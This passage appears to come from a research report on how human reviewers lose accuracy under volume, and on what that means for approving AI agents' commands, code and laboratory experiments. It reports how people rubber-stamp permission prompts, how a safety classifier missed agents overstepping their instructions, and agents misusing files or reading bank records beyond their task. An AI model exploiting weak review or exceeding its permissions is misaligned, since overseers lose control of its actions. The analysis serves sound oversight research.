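|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30 | 86% | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 24 | 15 | 63% | 1.2 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 60 | 6 | 33% | 3 | 0.99 | 2.0 |
| 120 | 3 | 18% | 6 | 1.09 | 4.9 |

When requests rise from 12 to 60 a day, he misses about 25 times as many harmful ones, because there are five times as many and he misses about five times the share of them. He catches less than twice as many. Under this curve he can never catch more than 1.2 a day, however many requests he opens, because he has 360 minutes and each minute of reading finds, on average, at most 1/300 of a harmful request (1/15 of 5%).

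The closest experimental support for the curve comes from people searching pictures for targets. *Errors in visual search* reports that misses of clearly visible targets look almost entirely random, so little besides more time and attention is likely to reduce them. But more of the faint targets were missed consistently, and extra time may not help with those. A reviewer who has never heard of sound-induced vibration won't find it in an hour, so reviewers' actual catch rate probably levels off below 100%.

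### When reviewing fewer requests catches more

The reviewer could also read 12 of the 60 requests carefully and let the other 48 through unread. If he picks the 12 at random, they contain on average a fifth of the harmful requests, and he catches about 0.5 of the day's three. He would catch 1.0 by skimming all 60.

Triage, which means sorting requests by risk so that only some receive full review, can reverse that result. If the sorting puts 80% of the harmful requests among the 12, he reads 2.4 harmful requests carefully and catches about 2.1. He misses 0.3 of those, and another 0.6 go through unread, so 0.9 harmful requests a day get past him instead of 2.0. Triage breaks even with skimming when the share s of harmful requests among the 12 satisfies

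s × 0.865 = 0.330,

which gives 38%. The sorting therefore has to do about twice as well as chance, which would put 20% there.

The break-even share depends heavily on the assumed curve. Suppose reviewers spend the first ten minutes of every review finding the relevant documents, just as the safety engineer had to find the old relief-valve calculation before he could judge the pump. A six-minute review then catches nothing, so carefully reading even 12 requests chosen at random catches more than skimming all 60. Triage also depends on who sorts the requests, and at Irving Oil's refinery the owners of changes often chose the wrong type.

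Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who approves the actions of AI agents. The reviewer stops every dangerous action for a set number of requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request until he stops only 20%. Sending him too few actions lets dangerous ones run without review, while sending too many wears him out. With a capacity of 25 requests, the best policy sent him 64% of 125 actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Sending him all 125 let through 57%. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people.

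In Turan's model, the reviewer gets worse as he handles more requests, while in the calculation above he gets worse as he has less time for each one. A break might help a tired reviewer recover, but a reviewer with six minutes per request would still have six afterwards, or fewer if the break came out of the 360 minutes.

### Faults that hardly ever turn up

Harmful requests are usually rare, and their rarity makes them easier to miss. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures, somewhat like airport X-rays, for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people give up each search sooner after a long run of correct "nothing there" answers.

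Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that some of those people had seen the tool but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They repeated the experiment with 20 young adults and let half of them correct their previous answer. Those who could not correct their answers missed 10% of tools when half of the displays contained one and 31% when 2% did. Those who could correct them missed 4% and 10%, and the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant. Many of the misses were therefore wrong key presses.

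That explanation suits a task in which people answer in under three seconds, but a reviewer reading a change request has longer to notice a slip. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, mixed 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into a hospital's daily screening over nine months. About 0.3% of the women screened there have cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single session, with cancer in half of them, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed.

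The two settings differed in more than rarity, since the radiologists knew that the second session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and that this would have made the effect smaller. They could not test rarity alone by raising the cancer rate in the clinic, because radiologists would notice if half of the patients had cancer. The study is still the best evidence here that rarity affects experts at work, though it doesn't separate rarity from the other differences.

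A person can miss a rare fault because she cannot tell it from a harmless feature, or because she demands more evidence before reporting it. Psychologists call the first a loss of sensitivity and the second a shift in criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in criterion but no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average is probably too high. The shift was also larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, presumably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Safety reviewers seldom get feedback on each approval, so the laboratory results may overstate the effect on them.

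Asking for stronger evidence of a rare event is partly sensible. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful. To keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible, a reviewer should refuse when the evidence is more likely to come from a harmful request than from a safe one by a factor greater than

((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of wrongly refusing ÷ cost of wrongly approving).

A reviewer can compare how likely the evidence would be if a request were harmful with how likely it would be if the request were safe, and refuse when the ratio exceeds a threshold. If wrongly approving and wrongly refusing are equally bad, the threshold should be 1 when half of requests are harmful and 19 when 5% are. If wrongly approving is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold at 5% drops to 0.019, and he should refuse unless the evidence points strongly towards safety. A reviewer goes wrong if he adjusts to how rarely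 he sees harm but not to how bad it would be.

One type of fault can be far rarer than faults overall. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the invented plant, reviewers might reject one form in twenty, mostly for missing drawings or wrong seals, and see an undersized relief valve once in several years. Most of their practice at finding faults would then be with other kinds.

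Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added known targets to a search and told people afterwards whether they had found them. This reduced misses mainly for the kind of target added. Eye tracking showed that people searched for the features of the targets they had been finding, and looked at no more items than before.

### Attention on a long watch

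Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Researchers have studied drifting attention since the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of one. They also missed more of these jumps after about half an hour.

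*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in watchers' performance, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. After 75 years, researchers still disagree about the cause. Watchers might become less able to see the signal, more reluctant to report it, or less likely to be looking at all. These explanations are hard to separate because someone whose mind has wandered reports fewer real signals and fewer false ones, as does someone who has become more cautious.

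*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) did not find the same decline in 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they found did not change over 200 consecutive cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. By the 200th case, they called back 3.2% of women for further tests, down from 4.7% at the start, and their average time per case had fallen from 74 seconds to 55.

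The analysis is observational, because the experts chose when to take breaks. But some pairs of experts read the same cases in opposite orders, and both became faster and called back fewer women, so the pattern did not come from easier cases at the end of a list. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women did find a small decline, with radiologists finding about 5% fewer cancers over their first 100 cases, along with 19% fewer false alarms.

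The English result also doesn't fully fit the assumed time curve. The experts spent a quarter less time on each case and found as many cancers, so reviewers may save some time by getting used to similar cases. But the experts controlled their own pace, and nobody cut their time to a fifth.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think reading mammograms differs from watching radar mainly because a radar signal disappears, while a mammogram stays on the screen for as long as the reader wants. In a study they describe of 22 airport baggage screeners, detection declined over time at high workloads but not at low or medium ones. A change request also stays available while the reviewer reads it, so the radar findings are a poor guide to reviewing requests. They apply better to someone who has to watch a running process and stop it in time.

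### The same prompt again

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. A reviewer who has approved thirty like-for-like pump replacements may recognise the thirty-first form and sign it before reading the flow rate. Unlike a shortage of time, habituation can cause misses on a quiet day, when the reviewer has time to read the form. It depends on how alike the requests look, while the rare-target effect depends on how few of them are harmful.

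The evidence for habituation among professionals is mixed. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats, but their responses to newly introduced reminders mostly did not decline over time. A clinician has also already considered a repeated reminder and probably had a reason to dismiss it.

There is clearer evidence that people miss things out of a habit of giving the same answer. In Fleck and Mitroff's study, people who could correct their answers missed 27% of the rare tools at first, but only 10% after corrections. Those who corrected a miss had noticed the tool a moment after pressing the key for "nothing there". Someone who approves a request by habit may notice the fault just as quickly, but that helps only if the work has not started and the approval can be withdrawn.

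### Several signatures

When more people are asked to sign, each may look less closely because others are signing too, an effect called diluted responsibility. Under the assumed curve, six people who each spend five minutes looking independently for the same faults together catch 86% of them, the same as one person who spends thirty minutes. If they each spend one minute, they together catch 33%, the same as one person who spends six minutes. Six signers who each spend less than five minutes therefore catch less than one person who spends thirty, but the form shows six names either way.

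Several reviewers may not independently check for the same mistake. At Williams the six departments had different checklists, so the maintenance reviewer's signature did little to protect against a mistake about pressure relief. In English breast screening two experts read each woman's scan, but at most centres the second could see the first's decision, and a second reader who agrees because the first seemed sure adds little.

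There is less direct evidence of dilution than the idea's popularity suggests. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe's group tried to stop people from missing rare targets. Having two people search together didn't help, and neither did forcing slower answers. The first result is a reason to be wary of relying on a second reviewer, but it doesn't show that the partners were leaving the work to each other. They may instead have shared a criterion because both expected to find nothing. The second result suggests that giving a reviewer more time may not help either if he still expects every request to be safe.

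### What it costs to say no

A reviewer who approves a request can move on, but one who refuses has to write down the reason, defend it and probably read the revised version. Suppose a refusal takes him an hour, an accident traced to his signature would be as bad for him as 1,000 hours of extra work, and one in 100 of the harmful requests he approves leads to such an accident. Approving a request he knows is harmful is then as bad for him, on average, as ten hours of extra work, so a purely selfish reviewer would refuse only when he thought the chance of harm was above 10%. If only one in 1,000 harmful approvals led to an accident traced to him, the average would fall to one hour, and he would gain nothing by refusing even when he was certain of harm.

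Few reviewers will be this selfish, because most also care whether people get hurt. But the calculation shows why pressure works on doubtful cases first. A reviewer who is sure that a vessel will burst will probably refuse to approve it, whatever the consequences for him, while one with a vague worry about a calculation he has not found may let it go.

Refusing a request also takes time from the others. If the reviewer with 60 requests a day spends an hour on one refusal, he has 300 minutes left, or five for each request. His catch rate then drops from 33% to 28%, so catching one harmful request makes him miss more of the others.

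Patent examiners must do extra work to justify a rejection, which also pushes them toward approval. Doctors may face a similar pressure when patients expect a prescription. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites research in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on. The usual explanation is that a prescription satisfies the patient and ends the visit sooner, but this is an assumption about the doctors' motives. Patients who come late in the day may also differ from those who come earlier.

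### The dispute over decision fatigue

The antibiotic finding is part of a larger argument about decision fatigue, the idea that making decisions is tiring and pushes people towards easier choices. The best-known evidence is a 2011 study of Israeli parole boards by Danziger and colleagues. Prisoners heard early in the day or just after a food break were much more likely to get parole than those heard later. The researchers' explanation was that tired judges fall back on the safe option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

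Critics argued mainly that the effect was overestimated. An unpublished replication found a weaker effect, and later studies of judges have had mixed results. In such studies, someone usually sets the order of cases in advance, and if harder or weaker cases tend to come later, the results will look like fatigue.

The theory is also too flexible about what tired people do. The easy choice for a parole judge is to refuse, while for a doctor with a coughing patient it is supposedly to prescribe. A tired safety reviewer might approve because that is quick, or refuse because nobody blames him for caution. Neither result is good evidence for the theory if both would count as support.

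Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tried to remove this flexibility by fixing their predictions and analysis before they had the data. They studied nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line who rate how urgently each caller needs care. They predicted that tired nurses would more often choose their own most common rating for that type of complaint, and would give higher ratings on average.

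The full dataset contained 231,076 calls, but the main tests used much smaller parts of it. The best test compared nurses working at the same time in the early afternoon. Those on the morning shift had worked about six and a half hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had taken about four. Callers reached them in effectively random order. Across 9,648 calls, the two groups' urgency ratings differed by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and the morning-shift nurses were hardly more likely to choose their usual rating. In a second test, which compared calls before and after breaks, the differences were small and in the opposite direction from the prediction. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times as likely under no effect of fatigue as under the predicted effect.

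The same data could have seemed to show fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at about eight in the morning and 21.1% at about midnight, but different people probably call at midnight. Andersson and colleagues suspect that many published fatigue effects come from overlooking differences like this.

Other researchers still treat decision fatigue as established. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including one on 605,835 forecasts by financial analysts, who were less accurate on days when they issued many. Analysts also have less time for each forecast on those days, so lack of time could explain the result as easily as fatigue.

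The Swedish study has limits too. It measured whether the ratings changed, not whether they were right, so nurses who made more mistakes in both directions could have looked unaffected. They also had software to guide them and took about 21 calls in a typical shift, with nearly five minutes between calls. The study is strong evidence against a large, general drift towards easy answers within an ordinary working day, but we can learn little from it about the accuracy of someone who handles hundreds of requests without a pause.

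It also doesn't address the lack of time. A nurse at the end of a shift could spend about as long on a call as one who had just arrived, but a reviewer with 60 requests can't give each one that much time, even in the morning.

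## What happens when people sign off a stream of machine proposals?

Doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, spent far less time on each case than the Swedish nurses did. Software proposed denials of payment requests, and the doctors signed them. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

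### Denials by the batch

Cigna's software checked claims against a list of the tests and procedures that the company accepted for each illness. It flagged claims that didn't match for denial and passed them to a company doctor, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees said that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

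The 1.2-second average comes from internal documents, and ProPublica does not explain how Cigna measured it. But the totals rule out careful review. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she spent 320 hours in those months on these claims alone, she had less than ten seconds for each.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody went without care because the reviews came after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but repeatedly declined to give details. A former executive objected that Cigna had been paying these claims before the system existed. Cigna's documents support him for at least one procedure, a nerve test. In 2014 the company estimated that adding the test to the list would let it turn down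 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million.

Cigna's incentives explain its doctors' batch-signed denials better than fatigue does. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. Batch signing removed that cost because nobody had to read the claims, and a monthly scorecard showed each doctor how many cases they had cleared.

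ProPublica's figures don't show how many of the denials were wrong. Cigna would have had trouble finding out, because it expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who did appeal, a doctor billed $350 for a vitamin D test, won after seven months when an outside reviewer judged the test necessary. If 10% of the 300,000 denials were wrong and 5% of those patients appealed, 28,500 mistakes would have gone undetected.

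### One dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. To test whether people stop dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it.

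Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier, which uses an AI model to judge each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If they had done as well on those as they did overall, they would have refused about 16, so the commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people too.

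Testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the organisers randomised when the command appeared, and testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. The drop fits review fatigue, but eliminating fatigue would still leave testers refusing only about 17% of the commands.

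### How far can the result be trusted?

Anthropic published the study to justify a product change. From 14 August 2026 it made the classifier the default on most of its plans, in a setting called auto mode, and it told customers that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. So the company had a reason to want the human figure to be low. The sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two points either way, which is too small to explain the gap, but the design of the test might explain it.

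The testers had no files of their own at risk. A tester who correctly assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage might have been far more careful with her own data. But people often try harder when they know someone is evaluating them. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

Clearly dangerous commands may also have been easy for the classifier. Anthropic reported in an earlier post that a version of it missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who checked every action carefully.

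Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode had defeated attacks hidden in web pages and files.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. If the safety system flags harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, that would also lower the auto-mode percentage.

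Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That is good advice only if people read such requests much more closely than the testers read theirs, and Anthropic's study did not test whether they do.

### Commands, plans and blanket permissions

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, in which the agent describes its intended work before starting. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people review plans more carefully. That may be true, but a larger share of plans may also deserve rejection, and rejection rates don't measure how many bad proposals people catch.

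People reject plans for many reasons that have nothing to do with danger. A user may prefer another approach or realise that she forgot to mention a requirement. Users also see a plan in plain language before work starts, whereas they see a command in code, often in the middle of something else. Any of these differences could make people more attentive to plans or more willing to reject them. To measure how often reviewers catch dangerous steps in plans, someone would have to plant some.

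Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which can do almost anything. These may be percentages of all users or only of those with rules, so either about half or about a quarter of users had given up almost all control over which commands it ran. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

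A blanket permission approves every later command of the same type, as well as the one under review. At the Torrance refinery, managers reused an old approval once, under conditions that nobody had properly checked. A rule that allows Python reuses the user's approval each time the agent runs a Python script, whatever the script does. Blanket permissions also make the 97% figure harder to interpret, because it covers only the prompts that people still see.

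### What a prompt leaves out

Even a reviewer with unlimited patience could not properly judge some approval requests. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, 158 of them involving confirmed harm. Users' approval decisions contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

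Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. The reports they rely on can't establish this, because people rarely file a report when an approval turns out fine. The reports do show that some prompts can't be judged from their text, and on those a rested reviewer would do no better than a tired one.

People say they pay more attention to riskier requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim and 21% that they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). About 77% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions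 at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests all looked alike.

If the 77% of survey respondents describe themselves accurately, they triage requests in their heads, which is a sensible use of limited attention. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The two groups are different, and the survey respondents were thinking of their own machines, which may explain the gap, but people may also overestimate how carefully they read.

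Yan's experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) suggests that people can make poor approval decisions even without a heavy volume of requests. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading bank records to help with a trip budget. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, the 113 participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. They had at most 13 decisions to make, hardly enough to cause fatigue. Some may not have minded the agent reading their bank records, though, in which case their approval was a real choice, even if Yan counted it as a failure.

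### Do experienced reviewers look less closely?

AI agents often submit finished code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone reviews before it joins the project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on public software projects. The researchers divided the reviews into tenths by how experienced the reviewer was at the time.

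| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the remaining reviews, the reviewer commented without deciding either way, so these approval rates aren't comparable with the 97% for permission prompts. The change varied by reviewer, with 52% becoming more approving and 28% less so.

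Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, mainly because comments fell by 22% as approvals rose. They argue that reviewers who had come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. That argument is weak because comments are a poor measure of inspection. If the code improved, a careful reviewer would find less to comment on. A reviewer with good reason to trust the code might also sensibly spend less time on it, just as a plant reviews a like-for-like replacement less than a new design.

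In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, the approval rate for agents' pull requests was about ten percentage points higher than the rate for people's. General weariness should have raised approvals of both. Either reviewers became less critical of AI code in particular or the code improved, and the companies behind the agents updated them during 2025. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly, so their data can't show which happened.

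### Double the output, with no more reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026, and it includes some evidence on quality. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they each completed. Output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

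The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without commenting. This is close to what a fixed capacity for careful review would produce. If the number of commented reviews per reviewer stays constant, the share of pull requests with comments should fall to 39% × 1.5 ÷ 3.1, or about 19%.

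A reviewer who finds nothing wrong may have nothing to write, so an approval without a comment is not necessarily a rubber stamp. If many reviewers had stopped reading, more faulty code would probably have gotten through, and developers would probably have reverted (undone) more changes. But the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

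There are several possible reasons for this. AI reviewers checked 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%, and may have caught what people no longer looked for. The human comments may never have prevented many reverts. Or the faults may take longer than a few months to appear. He and colleagues say that their measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems, and claim only that quality did not drop suddenly.

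The company cleared its backlog by sending fewer changes through careful human review, so its overall turnaround times would have misled a manager. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours, and the delay then shrank. But among those that a person commented on, the slowest tenth still took at least about 73 hours in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge.

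Other evidence suggests that the firm isn't unusual. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that AI-assisted coding had increased their review burden, and that this could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI projects from 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI and typically about eight percentage points fewer of the AI-written ones. The rate fell below 30% for developers who run fleets of agents, but it had been only about 50% for this group in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so some of the gap comes from who these developers are.

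### When is less scrutiny justified?

Reviewers can reasonably spend less time on requests that have become safer. The curve assumed earlier for the safety reviewer, in which t minutes of reading give a catch rate of 1 − exp(−t/15), shows how much less. Let p again be the harmful share of requests, and H the cost of approving a harmful one, measured in minutes of the reviewer's time. Another minute of reading is worth it as long as it prevents more than a minute's worth of harm. The best review time is therefore

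t = 15 × ln(p × H ÷ 15).

Suppose H is 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. The table compares a reviewer who cuts his time because the requests have improved with one who cuts it by the same amount because he is tired.

| | Harmful share | Minutes each | Catch rate | Harmful approvals per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 45 | 95% | 2.5 |
| Requests improve and the reviewer adjusts | 1% | 21 | 75% | 2.5 |
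| Requests stay the same and the reviewer tires | 5% | 21 | 75% | 12.5 |

The catch rate for planted faults falls equally whether reviewers are tired or have good reason to trust the proposals, so planted faults alone can't distinguish fatigue from warranted trust. Counting the harmful requests that get approved can distinguish them, because that number stays level when the trust is warranted and rises fivefold when reviewers are tired.

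If approving a harmful request did 1,000 times as much damage, the same improvement in the requests would justify shortening the review only from about 149 minutes to 124. A good record is therefore a much better reason to skim routine code than to skim a request that could kill someone.

The reviewer also needs to know that the requests have improved, and a short run of safe ones is weak evidence. If he reads 50 requests in a row and all are safe, he can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% are harmful. If he approved them unread, he knows only that he hasn't heard of any harm, and at Cigna reviewers would probably never have heard about most mistaken denials.

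Three kinds of data would help to tell trust from fatigue:

- **Repeat reviews.** Experts could re-examine a random sample of approved requests from early and late in each reviewer's experience, without knowing which were which, and count the harmful ones. The code that Yu and colleagues studied is public, so someone could still do this.
- **Recovery after rest.** A tired reviewer should improve after a night's sleep, while trust should carry over to the next day. If Anthropic's testers had come back the next morning, a return from 5% to 17% would have pointed to fatigue.
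- **Random workloads.** A company could randomly assign reviewers to heavy and light weeks while drawing their requests from the same pool. If the reviewers approved more harmful requests in the heavy weeks, better requests could not be the reason.

Comparing agents is of limited use for telling whether reviewers approve more out of habit or because an agent has earned their trust. A reviewer who trusts one agent because of its record has no reason to relax with another. In Yu and colleagues' data, approval rates among reviewers who had worked with several agents rose by 9 to 10 points for each of the three agents with enough data. Habit would produce a similar rise for every agent, but so would all three agents improving in the same year.

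## What does this predict for human sign-off on AI-planned experiments?

An AI system that plans physical experiments can send approval requests as quickly as one that writes code, but nobody can undo a reaction that has already run. Laboratory accounts published in 2026 show how many experiments these systems complete and which decisions people still make.

### Who approves what

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how GPT-5, a language model, designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Robots at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, prepared the mixtures and measured the protein, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. Over six months the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, or about 200 mixtures and three plates a day. The best mixture cut the cost of the protein by 40%.

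In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe no step at which a person approved an individual plate. GPT-5 generated about twice as many designs as the robots needed, and software rejected any that broke rules on volumes, layout or available ingredients. In the first three rounds, a second AI model acting as a principal investigator scored the designs that passed. People wrote the robots' protocols, prepared the reagents and bought new ingredients that GPT-5 suggested.

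Other laboratories put the human decision elsewhere. At Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, one scientist guided a team of AI agents through more than 50 active hours of X-ray measurements (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, 2026). The scientist decided what to look for, and software chose each spot to measure. At the University of Toronto, a researcher approved one set of limits for a whole campaign (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, 2026).

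Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026), in *From Prompts to Protocols*, tested a stricter design in simulated laboratories. Their agent can look up data freely but needs a user's approval before it changes anything. However, one approval may cover a single function of one device or an entire optimisation campaign, which can involve hundreds of experiments.

| Laboratory | Volume | What a person decides | What goes ahead without a separate signature |
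|---|---|---|---|
| Ginkgo | 36,000 mixtures in six months | Robot protocols and the list of ingredients | Each plate design |
| Brookhaven | 23 changes to the measuring strategy in over 50 hours | Each change of strategy | Each spot measured |
| Toronto | 20 measurements in one campaign | The campaign's limits, once | The order of measurements and the choice of repeats |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues (simulated) | 65 test protocols | Every operation that changes something | Looking up data |

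### One signature per mixture, plate or campaign

Suppose Ginkgo had wanted a person to sign off on the work, and a proper review took 30 minutes. The table compares the total hours needed for these reviews with the total for two-minute glances. A full-time reviewer has about 960 hours in six months.

| What one signature covers | Signatures | Hours at 30 minutes each | Hours at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
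| A mixture | 36,000 | 18,000 | 1,200 |
| A plate | 580 | 290 | 19 |
| A round of designs | 6 | 3 | 0.2 |
| The campaign | 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

Signing off on each mixture would take nearly nineteen people working full time, and even a two-minute glance at each would take more than one person's working hours. Each mixture ran in four wells, so signing off on every reaction would quadruple the total. The problem extends beyond Ginkgo. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory that has made more than 3,500 samples. Reviewing those at half an hour each would take more than 1,750 hours.

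Signing off on every plate design would take about eleven hours a week on average, but the work could be uneven because GPT-5 designed plates in rounds. The last round had 128 plates. If those designs arrived together, one reviewer would need 64 hours to read them, at half an hour each, while the robots waited.

Reviewing by plate also makes better use of the same hours. If the reviewer spread his 290 hours over separate mixtures, he would have 29 seconds for each and would catch about 3% of faults, under the curve assumed earlier for the safety reviewer. The same curve gives 86% for half an hour on one request, but this overstates the advantage of reviewing by plate, because a plate holds up to 78 mixtures and a fault in one of them is easy to overlook. If every well shares the fault, though, he needs to notice it only once.

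In the Ginkgo campaign, Smith and colleagues found fundamental design flaws of the shared kind in two of the 480 plates from the main six rounds, both after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 tried to change the fixed volume of a base ingredient to make room for others, and the wells received too much liquid. In the other, a mistake in converting nanolitres to microlitres meant that glucose and ribose were the only ingredients GPT-5 had added to any well.

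Software is better than a reviewer at catching the first plate's fault, because the check is repetitive addition of volumes, and the team changed its rules to prevent a repeat. A reviewer who opened the second design would probably have seen that most of the ingredients were missing, but only by paying attention after a long run of sound designs. Faults in one plate in 240 are nearly as rare as cancer was in the mammogram study, where radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Both faults spoiled an experiment but endangered nobody, so they indicate how often designs went wrong, not how often they were hazardous.

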